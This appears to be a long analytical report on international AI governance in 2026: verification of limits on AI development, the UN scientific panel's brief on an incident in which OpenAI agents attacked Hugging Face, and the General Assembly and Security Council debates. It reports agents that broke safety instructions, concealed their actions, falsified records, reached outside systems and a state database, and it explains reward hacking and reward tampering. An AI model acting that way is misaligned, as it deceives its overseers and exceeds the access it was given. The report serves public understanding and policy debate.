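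Whether these limits matter depends on the agreement. By early 2025 frontier projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, so a hidden site with 10,000 would compete poorly on its own. But some proposals cover much smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft Scher helped write, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that monitors clusters as small as 16 H100s. Satellites would be almost useless for finding clusters of that size.

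### Evaluators and whistleblowers

People inside a company can find things that counting chips cannot reveal, such as a skipped safety test or a model much stronger than any the company has released. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

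An AI company could admit outside evaluators quickly if it wanted to. But the evaluators could miss a project at another site, and if they depend on the company's invitation, they may hesitate to offend it, as METR found at OpenAI. They would also see more of the company's secrets than almost any other outsider, so it is hard to imagine American and Chinese companies admitting each other's evaluators soon.

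Evaluators would also have to rely on the weak tests that the UN scientific panel described in July, and a dishonest company might give them a weaker model than the one it uses. Techniques to catch this depend on secure chips. Existing chips may not be secure against a determined state, according to *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

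Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to ready because they need no new technology. An employee could report a hidden data centre or a false training record to inspectors in confidence, which would limit the exposure of secrets. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

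These programmes work best against projects that need many people. A small, loyal team could keep the project secret, and a government running it could frighten its staff into silence. The programmes will probably become less useful as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people will know enough to report anything.

None of these methods has to be very reliable alone. If two independent checks each have a 30% chance of catching a cheat, together they have a 51% chance, just above the 50% required in the example with a penalty of 2. But a cheat will look for the route with the weakest checks, and a state that can both hide a building and silence its staff may defeat two checks at once. Nobody has good estimates of the real detection chances.

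### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Guterres modelled his 2023 proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Weapons-grade uranium and advanced chips are similar in that both are physical goods that only a few expensive plants can make. But the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because its early inspections concentrated on individual facilities. Avellar and Grunewald note that the agency then began to consider everything it knew about a country.

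The IAEA, however, mostly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to cover the two leading powers, which makes it more like the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Inspectors under one of those treaties, a 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent, because no instrument can show in advance that a model will cause harm.

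Anthropic has listed further problems in a statement quoted by CFR, an American foreign-policy institute. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote, and the chips and data they use have many ordinary uses. It added that governments took decades to build earlier inspection systems and the trust behind them. A thief can also copy a stolen model endlessly, which is not possible with a stolen warhead.

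### What enforcement could cost

An inspection system strong enough to work could itself be dangerous. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches for chips, and whoever controlled the switches could shut down a rival's industry. Scher's list of 28 ways to enforce limits on research includes lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' work devices, though Scher says some may prove undesirable. Kratsios warned the Security Council about central control of AI in 2025, and these proposals give his concern some basis.

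Baker and colleagues share some of this concern. They would limit inspections to very large computing operations and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These are sensible protections, but inspecting only very large operations works only if smaller ones are not dangerous.

They may become so, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher cites research which found that developers had worked out around half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. AI may also speed up the search for such improvements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company's models rewrite the code that trains a small AI model so that the code runs faster. The average speedup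 rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

Chips still matter, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances help only at large scale. A limit on chips would therefore slow progress without stopping it. Over time, governments would have to lower the limit and inspect many more places to keep the same protection. Scher proposes restricting the research as well, which would make an agreement last longer but bring it much closer to the surveillance that critics fear.

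### The case for slowing down alone

Guterres's claim is stronger for a long pause by a developer with close rivals than for a short pause by a clear leader. The two-developer example assumes that whoever slows down alone immediately loses their position, but a clear leader may have time before rivals catch up. Followers also learn a lot from the leader, so they slow down when there is less to copy, which is why Gan's follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month gap.

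In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader uses those 12 months for safety research, and 27% if both pause for the same period. The leader can therefore get almost all the benefit of a one-year pause without the other country's cooperation. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to develop AI better than top human experts in every field can then end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is still 79% even if both countries pause for two years.

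Some of the domestic safety rules that Gan tests make the leader's own AI safer but raise the risk for the world. They slow the leader late in the race, which lets a less careful follower catch up when both have very powerful systems. A country has more room to pause than any one of its companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so a company that stopped for a year could lose its place even if the United States kept its lead.

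A developer might also slow down to set an example. Giving up revenue would show that it believed its own warnings, which calling for everyone to stop does not. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published by Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June call for a pause. A real halt would be harder to dismiss as marketing, but there is little sign so far that rivals would follow. Anthropic did not promise a halt of its own when OpenAI partly halted training after the July attack, though OpenAI was dealing with its own security failure and had not asked anyone to join it.

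## The UN scientists' brief and the General Assembly speeches, 21 and 22 September

The UN scientific panel's July report covered loss of control in only a few paragraphs. The panel returned to the subject on Monday 21 September in its first thematic brief, which examined the attack on Hugging Face. Leaders began speaking in the General Assembly the next morning, so Guterres had a new scientific document to support his farewell address, but others had little time to read it.

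### What the panel made of the July attack

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people want. The panel called the attack one of the clearest real-world warnings of this so far. It drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. METR had not studied how the behaviour arose in training, so the panel's discussion of training relies on OpenAI's own account and other research.

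The panel discussed training because it can produce misaligned goals. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did to earn its reward, so if the scorer is easy to fool, the model can learn to fool it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a gap between what the scorer measures and what the developer wanted, and reward tampering when it interferes with the scoring itself. The panel concluded that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it has done. If so, developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

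Bengio said in a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control. An agent needs a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it do so. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". OpenAI's tests were a kind of laboratory, but Hugging Face was not part of them.

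The surroundings were the easiest of these to fix, since OpenAI had left off safeguards it already used elsewhere. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security would not fix the training, and might fail once agents understood it well enough to plan around it.

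The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It defines loss of control by whether people can "reliably" steer or stop an AI system. OpenAI eventually stopped its agents in July, but one late success is poor evidence that people can do it every time. The panel wrote that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents. It did not predict that people would lose control of those agents, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. Borenstein, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that the brief warned of "a slight but real potential" of catastrophic and irreversible harm, though the panel had not estimated whether the odds were slight.

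The panel also made no recommendations, as its mandate requires. It reviewed how other high-risk fields, including aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, manage danger, and presented their methods, such as incident reporting, as options for governments. The panel noted that AI failures can cross borders and that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to spot every pattern. OpenAI's experience supports this, because the staff who handled a security problem on 5 July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. Unlike aircraft, however, AI systems may learn to hide their faults from inspectors. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said in the press release that such practices may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

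Lu also said "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which is advice. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, attributed the call to the panel as a whole. A government that suspected the panel of moving from science into policy could have cited this coverage, although the brief itself stayed within the rules.

The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's term for states acting together against threats to peace. The Security Council was due to discuss AI two days later.

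The panel released the brief as an advance unedited version and promised to post updates. The 21 September text was still current at the end of the month.

### Was it the model or the company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the attack was a failure of corporate oversight, and objected that the panel had treated it mainly as a failure of model alignment. They feared that governments would see the attack as a technical mystery, look for computational fixes and neglect "tried-and-tested corporate liability". They also questioned the choice of this incident for a first brief and criticised the panel as opaque. The United States had complained about transparency in February, but Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was unlikely to want the UN to leave AI alone.

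The criticism is a little unfair to the panel, which had named neglected cybersecurity as the default interpretation of the attack. Bengio's three conditions also include the environment, which OpenAI was responsible for. But the brief's title is about agents and misalignment, and the press release mostly describes what agents did or might do. A reader could easily focus on the models' motives and forget the people at OpenAI who decided how to run the tests.

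Liability has an advantage over the criminal hacking statute because a victim suing for negligence doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The threat of damages would have given OpenAI a good reason to switch on its monitoring software. Liability is a weaker deterrent against a disaster too large for the company to pay for. A company that wanted to avoid liability would also still need to know how to train agents that don't behave like this, which is the technical problem the panel described.

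The choice of incident is easier to defend because two companies and an outside investigator had published accounts of it, which is rare. A single well-documented case can show that something is possible, but not how common it is. Bengio said misaligned goals had also been observed in other cases.

### Guterres's farewell address

Guterres spoke on the morning of Tuesday 22 September, just before the general debate opened. He urged leaders to regulate AI, end wars, focus on climate change and overhaul the UN's institutions, according to *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026).

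On 22 September he said the world needed to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", along with the additional safeguards that the risks required. He was now asking governments to prepare for "pacing", a word the companies used, whereas on 16 September he had mentioned a slowdown only as something governments might come to want.

Guterres's call to advance the conditions for pacing was still cautious, because it would make a slowdown possible without requiring anyone to slow down yet. He had already described some of those conditions on 16 September, such as contact between the leading AI countries. The word "pacing" was also politically risky. Critics already suspected that pacing would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors, and Guterres was now asking for it by the same name, although he added "responsible".

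Guterres also went beyond the earlier remarks on weapons. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he told the Assembly, adding that machines must never make life-and-death decisions. He had made this demand before. His May 2025 message to diplomats, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, called for a legally binding instrument by 2026, and just over three months of that year remained when he gave his farewell address.

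Guterres's address also covered protecting children, as his July speech in Geneva had. Johnson, in *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a UN News report on the Geneva meeting, describes him insisting that any agreement put safety first, above all by protecting children from digitally generated manipulation and abuse. He also raised killer robots there and warned that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield. Pacing was therefore the newest part of his address to the Assembly.

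These dangers have different causes. An autonomous weapon may do exactly what its commander wants, and the objection is that a machine chooses whom to kill. People who make abusive images of children with AI fully control their tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something nobody had asked for. The panel's brief supports concern about such agents, but it offers no evidence on autonomous weapons because the panel is not allowed to study military matters. Guterres gave more governments a reason to care about AI by covering all of these dangers, but he also made it easier for an opponent to respond to what he said about robots and ignore the rest.

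Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026) quotes Guterres's warning of a "Great Fracture", in which the world would split into two opposing camps, each with its own economy, technology and security arrangements. Although the warning was not mainly about AI, such a split would make an AI agreement much harder to verify, because a Chinese chip industry with its own factories and machines would remove the chokepoint that lets inspectors count new chips. Guterres preferred a world with several centres of power that stayed connected and followed common rules, but he admitted that the world was mostly heading the other way.

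### Trump's reply

Trump spoke less than an hour later. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that he used the 37-minute speech to defend the American and Israeli campaign against Iran and set out his foreign policy priorities, with AI as one of several subjects. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier, in more careful language. No globalist scheme existed at the UN, where neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can make rules. The description fits some outside proposals better, such as the draft treaty under which a coalition would monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. Trump could also have argued that pacing would need inspectors and that someone would have to be in charge of them, which would have been a serious objection to what Guterres had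 just said. Instead, he called it a globalist scheme without making that argument.

Trump also announced that AI was now "officially called super intelligence". An American president can tell federal agencies what to call a technology, but not anyone else, and Borenstein noted that the leaders who spoke after Trump went on saying "artificial intelligence". The new name is grand, which is odd for someone trying to calm people down, and it is also confusing. When Coxon accused the companies of racing towards superintelligence, he meant something far beyond today's models. If every chatbot is called a superintelligence, the warning that Trump was rejecting becomes harder to state.

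He was slightly less dismissive than he had been on 14 September, acknowledging that "every major new technology brings challenges, and superintelligence is no exception." He then returned to ridicule and compared people who warn about AI with those who warn about the climate.

### The comparison with climate warnings

Trump said the AI warnings came from the people who had claimed that "we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming. He added that the name had changed to climate change because the planet was cooling. He concluded that people who had been wrong about one catastrophe should not be believed about another.

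The 12-year figure comes from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Governments had agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial levels. The panel found that, at the current rate, the world would probably reach that level between 2030 and 2052, and that staying below it would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. That was 12 years away, and many headlines presented 2030 as a deadline for saving the planet.

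Borenstein, who checked Trump's claims, wrote that the report warned of more dangerous extreme weather and said that reducing pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over 82 years. The report did not say that everyone would die. The 12 years run until 2030, so the prediction has not failed, and Borenstein reports that studies now expect the world to pass the threshold within the next few years, near the early end of the range. The planet has warmed by about 0.45 degrees Celsius in the past 12 years, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The term "climate change" has been in the name of the UN body since governments founded it in 1988.

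However, the exaggeration Trump described was real. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, said the world was going to end in 12 years if people did not address climate change, though she later said nobody should have taken her literally. Politicians and campaigners sometimes exaggerate scientists' findings, so it is reasonable to discount their claims about AI too. Reading the scientists' own work corrects for this, and their brief on AI, then a day old, predicted no catastrophe.

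Warnings about AI and climate change also come from mostly different people. Guterres and some politicians have warned about both, but Bengio, Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon work on AI, and none of them became known for climate forecasts.

Trump's version of the AI warnings was in one respect closer to the originals than his version of the climate report. Climate scientists had not predicted human extinction by 2030, but Coxon and Hubinger had both said that AI could kill everyone. Trump exaggerated this to say that AI "is going to kill us all".

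The climate panel's warnings are also easier to test than the AI panel's. In 2018 the climate panel named a quantity, a range of years and a level of confidence, so people can check its forecast. The AI panel gave no odds or dates for a severe loss of control. This was honest, because nobody has a good way to calculate them, but without them nobody can disprove the warning or count it towards a record of accurate forecasts.

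Associated Press' *FACT FOCUS* (2026) covered other parts of the speech and found several more inaccurate figures. For instance, Trump said that the United States and Venezuela together have more than 60% of the world's oil, but the highest estimate is about 22%.

### Where other leaders stood

Most of the leaders Borenstein quoted wanted more control over AI than Trump did, but they did not all want what Guterres wanted. French President Emmanuel Macron said, "We must act now to protect our children and our young people." His concern was harm that is already happening. A government can do a lot to reduce that harm by regulating the services children use, without waiting for the United States and China.

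Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called AI "the most consequential technology in the history of mankind" and said humans should be in the driver's seat. He said the choice was to compete, cooperate or slow down, and he preferred cooperation. Guterres and Amodei, by contrast, see a slowdown as something countries would cooperate on. Stubb supported talks and strong controls but did not commit to pacing.

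British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, speaking to business leaders on the sidelines, called for "a single set of global principles and standards" and said AI would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Principles would be easier to agree on than limits, but a close American ally was still asking for global standards on the day Trump rejected global control.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, presented the debate as a call for action in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a round-up published by China Daily. This fitted China's earlier call for the UN to play a central role. Beijing risks little by supporting safeguards in general while the United States publicly opposes them. Its willingness to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be a much better test of its intentions.

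Many countries fear being left behind while the United States and China race each other. The Group of 77 raised this in 2025, when it asked for help building AI capacity, and Guterres spoke in Geneva of the billions of people who cannot use the technology. For a poor country, the immediate problem may be too little AI. Slowing frontier AI development could help such countries if it gave them time to catch up with existing models. But if the leading powers enforced the slowdown by controlling who may buy advanced chips, they could keep everyone else dependent on American and Chinese companies.

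Ian Bremmer, the president of the political risk firm Eurasia Group and another former member of the UN's advisory body, thought dealing with AI could become one of the UN's most meaningful roles, as with climate change, but added that the UN's power was limited. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) similarly reported that during his decade in office, Guterres tried to make the UN a forum for governing new technology while major powers increasingly bypassed it.

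Leaders also had many concerns besides AI. The debate lasted six days, and the word that stood out at its close was "peace", according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). The clash between Guterres and Trump was newsworthy, but many governments had wars to discuss.

### Did both men oversimplify?

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought neither man had helped. One of them "turns it into a science-fiction movie", he told the Associated Press, and the other turns it into a "nonissue". He complained that both push people to take sides when nobody should be against adequate control of powerful autonomous systems. He was interested in debating which mechanisms provide that control.

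He was mostly right about Trump, who acknowledged "challenges" but spent his time talking about killer robots and failed prophecies. If Trump had wanted to show that national action was enough, he could have told the Assembly that his government had set up classified tests of frontier models and had taken two of those models off the market in June.

The description fits Guterres less well. Weapons that select and attack their own targets are a real military problem, and he has spent years asking for a treaty on them, although "killer robots" does sound like a film. His sentence about pacing also concerned mechanisms, but vaguely. He had been more specific at his press conference, where he explained why unverifiable pauses fail, and the panel had reviewed practical safeguards the day before he spoke. But the most memorable line in his address was about weapons, and people who heard only that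 line would have learned nothing about the new evidence on software, such as agents that falsify their records.

Hoffmann also did not address whether the American government should ever accept limits that other countries help to set. Trump and Guterres disagreed about this, though both thought governments should be able to restrain AI companies. Better engineering would not settle the question, because people who agree completely about the technical risks could still disagree about it.

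## The Security Council meeting of 23 September

On Wednesday 23 September, a day after Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected global control of AI, the Security Council met to discuss whether countries should set rules for the technology together. France, which held the Council's monthly rotating presidency in September, called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The agenda item was "Maintenance of International Peace and Security", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. The Council uses that broad heading for subjects that have no item of their own.

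The Council had debated AI several times since 2023 and held an informal dialogue on it on 2 September, according to *Aware but Unwired*, by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The centre's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the 23 September meeting as the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

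France had to explain why AI was the Council's business, since the Council deals with threats to peace, not faulty products. It argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. The Council already treats terrorists' efforts to get biological and chemical weapons as a threat to peace, so the argument works well for the misuse of AI.

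It works less well for loss of control, which looks more like an industrial accident. But a government that finds a foreign AI agent inside its systems may not know whether another government sent it. The Center on International Cooperation noted that Australia's prime minister announced such a case the same day, in which one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state database of health statistics. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases. OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of code, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests.

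### Bengio's call for licensing

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, spoke first. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told members that agents from leading companies had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways". He acknowledged that many people suspected a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had validated the behaviour. That is a good answer about what the agents did in July, but it does not settle what more capable agents will do. Bengio also went beyond his panel's brief when he called the dangers "real and imminent", since the panel had not said when a severe loss of control might happen.

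He mainly proposed that governments license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. It would also have to monitor and report all security incidents and carry liability insurance.

This would go further than the American arrangements of the summer, which did not cover models still in testing, such as those behind the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that had to approve a model before it was trained could also have set conditions on its testing.

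However, Bengio's own panel had concluded that nobody can currently show advanced AI agents to be safe. If regulators took the word "demonstrate" literally, licensing would amount to a pause on new frontier systems until the science improved. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept a very small risk of catastrophic failure, which engineers can estimate from long experience with engines and airframes. Nobody can yet estimate that risk for an AI agent, so regulators would have to choose a standard with little evidence to guide them.

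Insurers would face the same problem, because they price common risks well but are bad at pricing a disaster that has never happened. When the American nuclear industry began, private insurers would not cover the worst case, so Congress limited the industry's liability in 1957. An AI insurance requirement could end the same way, with taxpayers carrying the largest risks.

Bengio did not say who would issue the licences. National regulators could issue them under common standards, without a world authority, though developers might then move to the most lenient country. He also wanted countries to agree that nobody, including states, should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. That would cover military systems, which the Council's permanent members are unlikely to give up.

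He rejected the companies' claim that they are stuck in a race. "The race is not a law of nature", he said. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he replied, "They can." A company can slow down alone, but it risks losing its place to rivals. Bengio told the Council not to count on companies doing so, which is why he wanted rules.

Bengio's licensing proposal also raised a question about his role on the UN scientific panel, which may not prescribe policy. He published the speech on his own website, but news reports introduced him by his UN title, and a government that already distrusted the panel could fairly complain that he had mixed his own policy views with his UN role.

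### What the three executives asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke next, in person. He told the Council that people could lose control of the future to AI, and that companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and assessing their risks, fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share news of vulnerabilities.

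OpenAI would probably have failed Altman's own test in July, when it had not switched on its monitoring software for the agents that escaped. His rule also leaves open who decides whether a company's evidence is strong enough. He seemed to want governments involved. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

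Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who spoke by video, began with a benefit of AI. Anthropic had announced the discovery of a molecular machine that he said might offer a new way to edit genes. He then warned that people could misuse AI, for instance to develop biological weapons, and that AI's capabilities could grow faster than its developers' ability to control it.

Amodei proposed cooperation in three areas:

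- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier models and check whether others are keeping their commitments
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security

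His requests to the Council were more modest than the essay he had published 11 days earlier. Xinhua and the Associated Press reported no request about pacing, the essay's main theme. He may have thought the Council was more likely to agree on testing than on pacing.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, spoke last. He asked for stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what their agents did. He thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", by which he meant that attackers could have better tools than defenders, and a few companies or countries could have better tools than the rest. He wanted wider use of open-source AI to spread capabilities and control.

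Delangue also warned against describing AI in human terms or with images from science fiction, saying that fear should not drive decisions about it. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Who would check the companies

All four briefers wanted better reporting of incidents, but they differed on who should receive the reports. Altman wanted secure channels for governments and selected experts, while Delangue wanted the wider technical community to see the traces. Outsiders with full traces could find patterns that a company missed or withheld. But traces may contain customers' data, as well as working hacking methods that attackers could copy. Software companies already keep flaws confidential until they have fixed them. AI companies could treat traces the same way, provided that someone else decided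 how long they could wait before sharing them.

Bengio and Amodei also differed on who should judge whether a model is safe. Bengio wanted independent experts, and said science needed true independence from the companies. Amodei wanted states to be able to assess models. He had also offered to admit evaluators to Anthropic, which would come closer to what Bengio wanted if a regulator, rather than Anthropic, appointed and paid them.

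Bengio and Delangue differed most clearly on open models, although neither attacked the other. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so a licensing authority would probably refuse permission to publish the strongest ones. Bengio also wanted companies that host frontier systems to prove that those systems are not dangerous. If he meant to include sites that distribute other people's models, this requirement would place a large new burden on Hugging Face.

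Delangue's proposal responds to one of the dangers Bengio had listed, the concentration of power. Licensing could increase that concentration by leaving a few approved companies in control of the best models. But open release gives attackers and defenders the same tool, and attackers keep an advantage because they need only one serious flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. How well open models serve defenders therefore depends on how quickly ordinary organisations can use them to repair their systems.

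### The objection to company heads briefing the Council

Two of the companies before the Council sell the technology they want governments to control. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted that their chief executives were calling for a slower pace while still trying to advance their own models. It also reported that Nvidia, which profits when more people run AI on its chips, had a deal to acquire Hugging Face.

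Each man's requests suited his business in some way. A large company that already employs testers can more easily afford common tests. More use of open-source models would bring more people to Hugging Face's website, and compulsory sharing of agent traces would most burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run huge numbers of agents. This doesn't make the proposals bad, but it is a good reason not to let the people who made them write the details, since the choice of a test can decide which companies have to comply with a rule.

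The reply is that the Council needed information that only the companies have. OpenAI knew how its agents had behaved, and Hugging Face knew how they had got in. Briefers also have no vote, and Altman and Amodei were describing dangers from their own products, which most executives prefer not to do in public. Similarly, American air-crash investigators let the manufacturer help establish the facts but not write the conclusions.

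That is a reason to invite executives to give evidence, but a weaker reason to choose these four witnesses. Xinhua reported in Chinese that all four thought rapid AI development posed risks and challenges for regulators. Delangue came closest to being a sceptic. Nobody made Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience over control, and Zuckerberg, who a week earlier had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, did not speak. The Council could have learned more by also hearing from someone who knew the technology and disagreed.

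No Chinese company spoke either. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were reportedly invited, but *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives a French official's list of speakers from the eve of the meeting, which included only the four who spoke. Xinhua named the same four afterwards. None of these reports explains why the Chinese companies were absent. Their evidence would have been useful, because a common test has little value if the American companies' main rivals do not use it. Only China's ambassador could speak for the Chinese side, and he represented the government.

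### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios again spoke for the United States. He said that worries about control were not a reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. He wanted governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices. He also said that the United States wanted its allies and partners to benefit from AI.

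The administration had explained the thinking behind this in June, when Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in Washington that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, not something to restrict. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he wanted free-market countries to work together on new technology instead of each trying to build everything at home.

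Kratsios had a point about national expertise. A country without people who can test a model cannot judge a company's claims about it, and a UN body would not quickly change that. His approach also avoids giving rival governments a say over American companies. But it offers little to a country harmed by someone else's AI. Australia's institutions, however good, have no authority over how OpenAI runs its tests in the United States, and exchanging best practices would not give them any.

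He also told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This more careful form of the American objection was about where talks might lead. But before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Amodei asked the Council for something similar. The administration therefore objected more to a global institution than to the idea of warning a rival.

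### China and Russia

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and hoped countries would soon agree on a framework with broad support. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) concluded that China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

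Much of Fu's statement was about access to AI. He said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, and that exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides would hold back progress and leave the world with incompatible systems, according to Xinhua. He also said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Although he did not name the United States, his remarks would have brought to mind its restrictions on chips and its partnerships with allies.

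Some of these arguments are right, and they appeal to countries that fear being left behind. Incompatible standards would make it harder to compare test results or trace an incident. But the arguments also serve Chinese companies, which gain if other countries are free to buy their products and if Washington relaxes its controls. Fu also encouraged open-source AI, as Delangue had. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so strict limits on publishing models could hurt China more than they would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

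Fu also promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China initiated, and called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. China says the UN should have the main role, but it is also building an institution at home where it would have more influence.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide its own controls. He wanted international talks to be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus. Consensus would let any participant block an agreement, and talks between governments would leave companies without a formal role. Russia was closer to the United States than to China on who should make the rules, though Moscow and Washington have very different ideas about how open the result should be.

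How much human control matters depends on what a state counts as control. Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that a Russian drone, seemingly using AI, had chosen its own target in August and killed three Ukrainians. If he is right, Russia's willingness to let each state set its own limits affects Russia's neighbours.

### France, Britain and the elected members

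Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them. This is close to Amodei's idea of pacing, though Barrot may not have meant the same remedy. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, and he compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. His ambitions were the hardest to reconcile with the American position. As president, France could choose the subject and invite the speakers, but it had no power to impose those ambitions.

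Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right", going further than Guterres, who had asked governments only to listen. Miliband wanted AI companies to be transparent and governments to be better prepared for incidents. He also repeated Andy Burnham's promise to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would seek common principles and standards that provide "transparency and access", according to the Danish report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026). Transparency would probably mean that companies disclose risks and incidents, and access would mean that outsiders can test their models. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models.

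Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker". NTB's *Burnham*, a Norwegian agency report, quotes him citing Britain's alliance with the United States, its ties to Europe and its work with China, India and Brazil. The G20 has advantages for this job because it includes both leading AI powers, has no formal veto, and is small enough for leaders to negotiate. But its agreements are political promises, and it normally works by consensus, so a determined member can still block or weaken a text.

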